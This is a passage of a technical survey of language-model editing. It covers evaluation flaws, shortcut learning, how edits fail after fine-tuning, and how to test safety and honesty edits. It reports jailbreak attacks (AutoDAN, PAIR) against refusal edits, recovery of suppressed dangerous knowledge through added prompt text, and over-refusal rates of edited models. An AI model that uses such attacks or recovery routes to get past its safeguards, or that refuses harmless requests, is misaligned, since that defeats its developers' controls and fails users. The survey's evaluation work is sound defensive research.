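An edited fact also rarely carries over to questions that require a further step of reasoning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, tested this with MQuAKE, a benchmark of such questions. After ROME edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 98.4% of the edited prompts but answered only 23.9% of the multi-step questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 25.0% before editing.

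### How test procedures inflated success

Published success rates also depend on how researchers test the edited model. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the apparent success to teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct earlier tokens.

Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and, for simplicity, each word is one token. A model that would have answered "Wilhelm Wien" gets the first word right. The test then replaces "Wien" with "Conrad", and the model may well continue with "Röntgen". If it does, it scores two out of three, even though its own answer would have been wrong. The usual test also stops after three words, so it misses anything the model would have added.

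Yang and colleagues built a more realistic test, in which the model receives ordinary task instructions, continues from the text it has already generated and ends the answer on its own. A second language model judges the whole answer. They also assembled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets. The table shows success after single edits to Llama-3-8B on QAEdit questions that the model originally got wrong.

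| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning one layer) | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| ROME (corrected code) | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| WISE (separate memory for edits) | 91.0% | 12.1% |
| GRACE (separate memory for edits) | 99.9% | 1.8% |

The average across all the methods and three models fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. It also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions were not the main cause.

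For ROME and MEMIT, cutting answers short inflated the scores more than teacher forcing did. In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8B, removing teacher forcing, so that the model continued from its own words, lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1%. Under a stricter way of marking, letting the model finish its answers lowered the score from 78.3% to 55.6%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One correctly said that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The score for full answers therefore depends on whether the model can stop as well as whether it has learned the fact.

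After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate in the realistic test was about 9%. FT-M's rate was about 40%, while ROME's and MEMIT's were 0.2% or less.

Tests of safety edits usually have the model generate text freely, which avoids teacher forcing. But they can still overstate success by counting endless repetition as a safe answer, as happened with some DINM edits.

### The shortcut argument

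Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that these failures result from what editing methods optimise. They start from adversarial examples in image recognition, where a small amount of carefully chosen noise can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, although the picture still looks like a panda to a person. Neural networks therefore contain shortcuts, which change the output without a corresponding change in meaning.

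An editing method searches for a small change to the weights that produces a chosen output. The change would satisfy this objective equally well whether the model learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English or only linked the name "Darrieux" to the word "English". Standard tests can't distinguish the two because "English" is the right answer to every question they contain.

Liu and colleagues therefore edited some models with statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and others with the same statements negated with "not", then tested each model on both versions. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed the sentence with the edited word after MEMIT edits.

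| Edit | Test | Is the edited word right? | CounterFact | zsRE | WikiCounterfact | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | "is" | Yes | 98.2% | 95.5% | 77.5% | 96.7% |
| "is" | "is not" | No | 69.4% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 60.0% |
| "is not" | "is not" | Yes | 97.8% | 94.8% | 73.7% | 95.6% |
| "is not" | "is" | No | 81.5% | 83.5% | 43.6% | 79.0% |

On three of the datasets, the model usually gave the edited word even when it was wrong. On the fourth, WikiCounterfact, the nine methods produced the wrong word only 4% to 8% of the time with ordinary edits and negated tests, which doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine collapse on all four datasets. The tables also lack a baseline from unedited models, which might sometimes complete "is not" with the same answer they would give for "is".

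ROME's design suggests a simpler explanation for the failure on negated prompts than an adversarial shortcut. MEMIT and its relatives take their key from the last token of the subject, and a language model attends only to earlier tokens. The vector at "Darrieux" is therefore the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, so the edit adds the same value there in both cases, and only later processing can account for the negation. The practical failure is the same under this explanation, but it is tied to this family of methods rather than to editing in general.

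In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked edited models whether the new fact was true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 98.2% when completing the sentence but 64.6% when judging it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 93.4% and 37.3%. The correct answer was always "true", so a damaged model that called every statement true would have passed. General damage may also have lowered some scores, because each model had received 2,000 edits, the same number that disrupted unrelated answers in Rizwan and colleagues' experiment.

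### Whether the argument applies to safety edits

The argument applies most directly to DELMAN, which uses a harmful word as the key. If the preceding words are the same, the vector at "bomb" is the same in "bomb disposal" as in "bomb making", so a request about disposal plays the same role here as a negated fact does in factual editing.

Other safety edits include the kind of negative example that Liu and colleagues find missing. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared orders to lie with orders to tell the truth, and Liang and colleagues used a formula that penalises changes on harmless prompts. Indirect evidence suggests that a wider range of examples helps. Chen and colleagues trained a separate network, IBKE, on a large and varied collection of edits to adjust each weight change so that it would generalise without affecting unrelated answers. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the multi-step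 questions was 47.9% with IBKE and 23.9% with ROME. Adding a little more training data, including some from the same benchmark, raised IBKE's accuracy to 88.8%. Much of the benefit therefore depended on training examples that resembled the test.

Contrasting prompts rule out only shortcuts that would fail on them. Chu and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in the harmful word. A component that reacts to dangerous words regardless of what the user wants would separate these pairs perfectly, and over-refusal did rise in five of their six models.

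The test results for safety edits are mixed. The honesty edit worked on new single-turn formats in all four models tested but failed in two when the model had already given an answer. Rescaled models looked much less safe against regenerated attacks than against old ones. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* tested DINM and FT-M on 100 harmful requests in English and eight other languages, counting both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. Even when the edit and the test were in the same language, only DINM on Qwen2-7B worked consistently. In the other models, DINM was much less effective, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and some edits made the model less safe. Edits made in English did little to protect most models in other languages.

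The shortcut argument therefore gives good reason to distrust any safety edit tested on the same kinds of contrast as the prompts that produced it, but it doesn't show that every safety edit is superficial.

### Suppressing an answer and removing it

An edit removes knowledge if the weights no longer contain it, so no prompt or change to the model's activations can recover it. It suppresses knowledge if the old answer remains in the weights and the edit only makes another answer more likely. Either kind of edit can pass a test on the original question.

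Ma and colleagues found that edited models sometimes revert to their old answers, and they conclude that edits suppress those answers. Their results with passages support this particularly well, because the old answer came back in 14.5% of cases after MEMIT and 26.3% after ROME even though it did not appear in the passages for the model to copy.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tested whether text placed before the edited prompt could bring back the old answer. They used, for example, a summary of the old answer's Wikipedia page or a question that mentioned the old answer. With the Wikipedia summary, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer in 55.0% of cases after ROME and 72.5% after AlphaEdit, although both edits had succeeded on every prompt without added text. These rates exaggerate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues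 built the test set from cases in which edits had already proved vulnerable.

They then replaced parts of the model's activity on the plain prompt with the corresponding parts from the prompt with an opening. In the early layers, the opening weakened the new answer at the subject's name but did little to strengthen the old one. In later layers, certain attention heads brought the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word. ROME and MEMIT had edited only earlier MLP layers, not these heads. The openings mention the old answer, so the heads may partly have been copying it, but Xie and colleagues traced the effect to particular directions in the heads' output matrices. They found a similar pattern in models that were supposed to have unlearned information.

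These findings agree with the earlier experiment in which a mask restored edited facts, and with the evidence that preference training bypasses toxic vectors instead of deleting them. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) also found that information deleted by editing can sometimes be recovered. Suppression may be enough to stop a chatbot from insulting its users, but it is a weaker safeguard for dangerous knowledge in a model that anyone can download.

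### Whether edits survive later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and kind of fine-tuning. The table shows the success of 1,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions unrelated to the edited facts.

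| Model | Editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning weakened most edits, but how much depended heavily on the model. Full fine-tuning barely affected edits to GPT-J but erased most edits to Llama-2. Losing an edit did not always bring back the original answer. In one case, an edit changed the answer from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered London.

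Fine-tuning also tends to erase edited facts more than facts learned in pretraining. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned edited copies of GPT-2 XL on four kinds of data. The models retained about 80% of their pretrained facts in each case, but generally a smaller share of the edited ones. Results in Llama-3-8B were similar.

The two studies conflict on whether freezing the edited layers protects the edits. Wen and Zhang found that edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones when they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48. In a test by Cheng and colleagues on Llama-2, training only the unedited layers cut the success rate of 100 AlphaEdit edits from 96% to 72%, while training every layer left it at 98%. They suggest that training fewer layers makes each of them change more. However, in their main results for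 the same model, method and dataset, training every layer cut the success rate to between 48% and 66%, so this comparison needs repeating.

There is less evidence about safety edits. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) tested edits that stop image generators from producing unsafe pictures, and found that later fine-tuning partly reversed them. Of 43 pictures labelled safe after the edit, 12 moved to another category after fine-tuning. In language models, Zhao and colleagues made refusals more durable by training only neurons that ordinary tasks don't use, but later training on mathematics still weakened the refusals.

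### What a tester should vary

A tester should run every prompt on the unedited model too, let both models finish their answers, and count repetition as a failure. The table lists suggested variations for testing an edit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

| What to vary | Tests to include |
|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrases, requests that refer to the dangerous thing only by a pronoun, and harmless requests that contain the dangerous word |
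| Format | Direct questions, gaps to fill in, true-or-false judgements, and requests that follow a long document |
| Language | Languages with little training data, with the same requests in each |
| Conversation length | The request in the first message, after several related messages, and after the user has objected to a refusal |

Tests should also combine these variations. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, MEMIT scored 81.2% after a passage and 73.4% on fill-in-the-blank questions. If the two difficulties acted independently, about 60% of edits should have survived both, but only 43.9% did.

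## Limiting the damage and deciding whether to accept an edit

An editor can limit damage by restricting the changes an editing formula makes to the weights, or by measuring the result and rejecting an edit that does too much damage. RECT reduces an edit after the formula has produced it, as does mixing the edited weights with the original ones. Two newer methods build the protection into the formula.

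### Projecting an edit away from stored keys

MEMIT balances the error on new facts against the error on old ones, so old answers can shift a little with every edit. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed removing the part of the update that affects old facts. Put the keys of the facts to preserve side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. Their method looks for an update $\Delta'$ with

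$$\Delta' K_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (W + \Delta')K_0 = WK_0$$

The updates that satisfy this condition form the null space of $K_0$. Adding one of them to the matrix leaves its output for every stored key unchanged.

1. Run the model on 100,000 facts chosen at random from Wikipedia and record their keys.
2. Calculate $K_0K_0^\top$ and find its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the sampled keys lie along it.
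3. Discard the directions with eigenvalues above 0.01. Put the others side by side as the columns of $U$ and form the projection matrix $P = UU^\top$.
4. Solve for the edit as MEMIT does, but only among updates of the form $\Delta P$.

The matrix $P$ doesn't depend on the new facts, so an editor needs to calculate it only once. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B using the projection, the model preferred the new answer on 98.9% of the edited prompts, compared with 65.7% after MEMIT. On neighbouring facts, it preferred the true answer 67.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT. The unedited model scored 89.5% on those neighbouring facts, so the score still fell by about 22 points with the projection.

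A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, and suppose that every sampled key lies along the first axis. The projection then allows changes only along the second. The editor wants the key (1, 1) to return (2, 1), and uses the smallest change that achieves this:

$$\text{without projection: } \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{with projection: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

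| Key | Original output | Edited without projection | Edited with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 0), in the sample | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), missing from the sample | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) |

The projection fully protects the sampled key, but the edit must then act through the second axis alone, which doubles its effect on the key left out of the sample. If the edited key were (2, 0), the projection would remove the whole edit. For a safety edit, the sample would need to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a sample of encyclopedia facts contains few of those.

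Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the AlphaEdit experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They matched the main scores on the three original models, but not all the measures of text quality. Results on newer models were uneven. In Llama-3.2-1B, the score on neighbouring facts fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. Performance held up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. They note that the null space comes from one fixed sample, so the guarantee applies only to that sample. Large numbers of edits also harmed performance on ordinary tasks and refusal behaviour. They measured refusal behaviour with XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous as well as harmful ones.

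### Penalising changes to sensitive weights

The projection may also do less in practice than in theory. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaEdit's matrix $P$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was almost the identity matrix, because only a few dozen of the layer's 14,336 directions exceeded the cut-off for removal. Switching the projection off barely changed the edits' success, generalisation or locality. Lowering the cut-off removed more directions, which improved locality but made the edits work less well, because some of the removed directions carried information that the edits needed.

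Another part of AlphaEdit's formula, which penalizes the overall size of the update, had much more influence. When this penalty was very weak, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as edits accumulated. This fits the view that drift from the original weights causes some of the damage.

FisherEdit keeps a penalty on size but makes it heavier for weights to which the model's predictions are more sensitive. It measures sensitivity with the Fisher information, the average squared derivative of the loss over $N$ examples:

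$$F_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_t)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^2$$

The update then minimises

$$\lVert \Delta K_1 - E \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_p \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

Here $K_1$ contains the keys of the new facts, $E$ the changes in output that those facts require, and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits. For small changes, half of the last sum (without $\lambda$) approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the edit, if we ignore interactions between weights. The penalty therefore limits changes in the model's behaviour. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, such changes predicted forgetting much better than the distance between weights did.

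Suppose two weights each receive an input of 1, and an edit must raise their combined output by 1. If their Fisher values are 9 and 1, the smallest possible penalty is 0.9, which comes from adding 0.1 to the first weight and 0.9 to the second. Adding 0.5 to each would give a penalty of 2.5.

Between 200 and 1,000 CounterFact edits with FisherEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose 2.6%, from 10.83 to 11.11. AlphaEdit caused a larger increase and noticeable drops on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. FisherEdit kept scores stable on these and four other tests. Yang and colleagues estimated the Fisher values from 1,000 MMLU questions, so they measured which weights matter for multiple-choice answers rather than for ordinary text. Someone editing refusals could estimate them from harmless requests instead.

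FisherEdit produces only slightly better edits than AlphaEdit. On Llama-3, its average over success, generalisation and locality was 88.8%, compared with 87.7% for AlphaEdit, and tuning AlphaEdit's size penalty narrowed the gap to 0.3 points. Over three random orderings of the edits, locality was almost the same for both methods (73.9% and 73.8%), and FisherEdit's lead came mainly from generalisation. FisherEdit needs much less preparation time, 18 minutes instead of almost 11 hours. All these edits concern facts, but DELMAN uses MEMIT's update, so an editor could try either form of protection with DELMAN and would still have to test the edited model.

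### Setting up the comparison

An editor should write down the limits on damage before testing, and use separate prompts for choosing the settings and for the final test. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did both for their edit against sexism. One of their limits let compliance with harmless style instructions fall by at most five percentage points. They chose settings using 24 such instructions, so an acceptable edit could fail at most one more than the original model. The chosen edits all passed, but passing a five-point limit means little with so few prompts, and in the final test two of the models followed far fewer style instructions than before.

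The tests should cover the unedited model, the edited model, the unedited model with a system prompt asking for the same behaviour, and the unedited model with activation steering. If the prompt works as well as the edit and does less harm, the case for the edit depends on whether someone else will control the prompt or download the model.

### Testing the target behaviour

The first test uses held-out prompts of the same kind as those that produced the edit. An edit can fail by changing nothing, or it can appear to work only because of how the tester scores the answers. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues scored true and false statements separately to catch models that call every statement true, and rejected any setting that made the model five points less honest on either type.

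Their first automatic grader, which searched for keywords, favoured the edit by about 30 points until they added a language model as a judge. In a later sample, the judge's honesty ratings were higher than human raters' by 25 points for steered answers and 28 points for answers given under an honesty prompt, but close to theirs for edited answers. A grader's errors can favour any version of the model, so people should check answers from every version.

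The second test changes the wording, format and language of the prompts. If an edit stops working in a new format, that suggests it changed the model's response to particular phrases. Editing can also work better than steering when the format changes. On single-turn prompts in a different format from the one used to build the intervention, edited models answered honestly 95.8% of the time, compared with 83.4% for steered models. In the worst combination of formats, steered Llama was honest only 15.4% of the time, while the lowest figure for any edited model was 80.9%.

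The results against an English honesty prompt were less consistent. When the instruction to lie was in Spanish or Chinese, the edit beat the prompt by 6 to 8 points in Phi-4-mini but trailed it by about 3 points in Qwen2.5-3B.

### Measuring the damage

Ordinary benchmarks come third, and a large drop on any one of them deserves attention even if the average hardly moves. The honesty edit had the largest overall effect on honesty, but it also caused the largest drops on MMLU and IFEval. It lowered MMLU scores by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 1.8 for steering and 1.3 for the honesty prompt. It lowered IFEval scores by 6.2 points, compared with 2.0 for steering and 0.3 for the prompt.

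How a benchmark is scored can change whether an edit seems acceptable. The honesty edit lowered Llama's MMLU score by 8.4 points when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters. They also had both models write out answers to a smaller sample of questions that the unedited model had answered correctly. The original was right 92.4% of the time and the edited model 60.5%. Scoring written answers is closer to what a user would experience.

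The fourth test is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A sudden jump in perplexity indicates a collapse, and a moderate rise indicates milder damage. Perplexity also allows a fair comparison between an edit and steering, since either can usually achieve more by disturbing the model more. In Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest steering settings made 93% of answers honest on one benchmark and 97% on another, but perplexity rose to 1.62 times the original. A system prompt doesn't affect this measurement, because the test text is run without the prompt.

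The fifth test, for over-refusal, should also count answers that avoid a harmless request without refusing it, such as the corrected stories from the honesty edit. The honesty system prompt sometimes reduces compliance with harmless requests more than the edit does. Qwen2.5-3B complied with 80.7% of legitimate requests for false statements before any intervention, 72.7% after the edit and 64.0% with the prompt. For Llama, the prompt barely reduced compliance, while steering reduced it even more than the edit did.

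### Hostile prompts and shifted inputs

The sixth test uses prompts from an attacker who can adapt to the edited model. Chu and colleagues compared their rescaling edit with steering and with SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several slightly altered copies of each prompt and combines the results. The table shows the share of safe answers to 100 attack prompts.

| Defence | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen3 |
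|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 45% | 59% |
| SmoothLLM | 100% | 92% | 99% |
| Activation steering | 82% | 70% | 96% |
| Rescaling edit | 98% | 95% | 100% |

The edit was about as effective as SmoothLLM, which made six altered copies of each prompt and needed roughly six times the computation. But this comparison used a fixed set of attacks, and the edited Mistral did much worse against regenerated ones. A fair comparison would give the attacker the same chance to adapt to SmoothLLM and to steering.

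The test should also include several kinds of attack. The edited Qwen2.5 gave safe answers to 93% of the prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves fluent text over many rounds, but it remained weak against PAIR.

The last test, which is missing from the research on safety edits, uses shifted inputs. The edit has reduced general robustness if accuracy falls more on misspelt, translated or reformatted questions than on the standard versions. Comparing the edited model with the unedited model plus a system prompt helps to explain a loss. If both decline as many misspelt questions, the cause may be greater caution rather than damage to the weights.

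### A perplexity limit applied to six rescaled models

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues rejected any setting that raised perplexity above 1.15 times the original. Chu and colleagues did not use this limit, but they published the figures needed to apply it. In the table, the benchmark loss is the average over MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a description) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The last column shows the rise in safe answers under regenerated attacks.

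| Model | Perplexity, before and after | Ratio | Within 1.15? | Average benchmark loss | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 10.05 → 10.85 | 1.08 | Yes | 1.5 points | 21 points |
| Llama 2 | 11.62 → 18.35 | 1.58 | No | 2.8 points | 34 points |
| Mistral | 9.90 → 10.90 | 1.10 | Yes | 2.0 points | 26 points |
| Guanaco | 10.51 → 11.70 | 1.11 | Yes | 0.2 points | 8 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 9.41 → 13.00 | 1.38 | No | 4.1 points | 40 points |
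| Qwen3 | 13.07 → 15.94 | 1.22 | No | 1.6 points | 36 points |

Three of the six models fail, although the average benchmark loss over all six is only 2.0 points. A perplexity ratio of 1.15 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token has fallen by 13%. In Llama 2 it fell by 37%. Chu and colleagues call the increases in perplexity modest, which is reasonable for Llama 3 but not for Llama 2 or Qwen2.5.

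Benchmarks can miss this damage because a multiple-choice score changes only when a different option becomes the most likely. Perplexity responds to every change in probability, including many that a user would never notice. Llama 3 and Qwen3 lost almost the same amount on the benchmarks, but only Llama 3 stayed within the limit.

The average also combines very different results. Qwen2.5 lost 7.7 points on PIQA and 5.4 on WinoGrande but only 0.6 on HellaSwag. Guanaco lowers the average loss, but its edit also improved safety the least. The three models that fail the perplexity limit are the ones whose safety improved most, so anyone applying the limit would reject the most effective edits.

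Suppose the editor also rejects any edit that raises refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points, similar to the limits in the sexism experiment. None of the six models then meets both limits. Llama 3 and Guanaco now fail, with increases of 6.5 points each, and so does Mistral, with an increase of 16.7. Llama 2 passes the refusal limit because its refusals fell, but it has the worst perplexity ratio.

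### How much depends on the threshold

The perplexity limit of 1.15 has no theoretical basis. At 1.10, only Llama 3 would pass, and Mistral would miss by about a tenth of a percentage point. Four models would pass at 1.25 and five at 1.40. The ratio also depends on the test text, and a model that predicts encyclopedia articles less well may still work well in conversation.

How much a perplexity limit restricts an edit can depend on the task. In Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-32B, edits within the limit reached 97.9% honesty on LIARS' BENCH, and a looser limit would not have improved the score. An honesty prompt did slightly better, at 99.0%. On AI Liar, the best edit within the limit reached 83.0%, and a limit of 1.3 would have allowed 88.6%, while the prompt reached only 32.9%. An editor might reasonably use the prompt for LIARS' BENCH and accept a looser limit for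 AI Liar.

Adding a limit can also change how methods compare. When the researchers required MMLU accuracy to stay within five points of the original, the edit's lead over the best alternative for Llama on LIARS' BENCH rose from 0.4 to 14.6 points. This is probably because the limit excluded the strongest steering setting, which had lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by 8.3 points.

Reporting the safety gain and the damage at several edit strengths is more informative than reporting a single pass or fail. The acceptable balance depends on how the model will be used. A service that answers children's questions can tolerate more over-refusal than a programming assistant, and it may not need high scores on graduate-level science.

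If an edit fails, a weaker version may still be worth trying. The Llama 2 edit scaled both attention heads and neurons, but scaling the heads alone produced most of the safety gain against the old attacks. An editor could measure the perplexity of the heads-only version, then repeat the other tests, since a weaker edit may no longer work on new wordings or against regenerated attacks.
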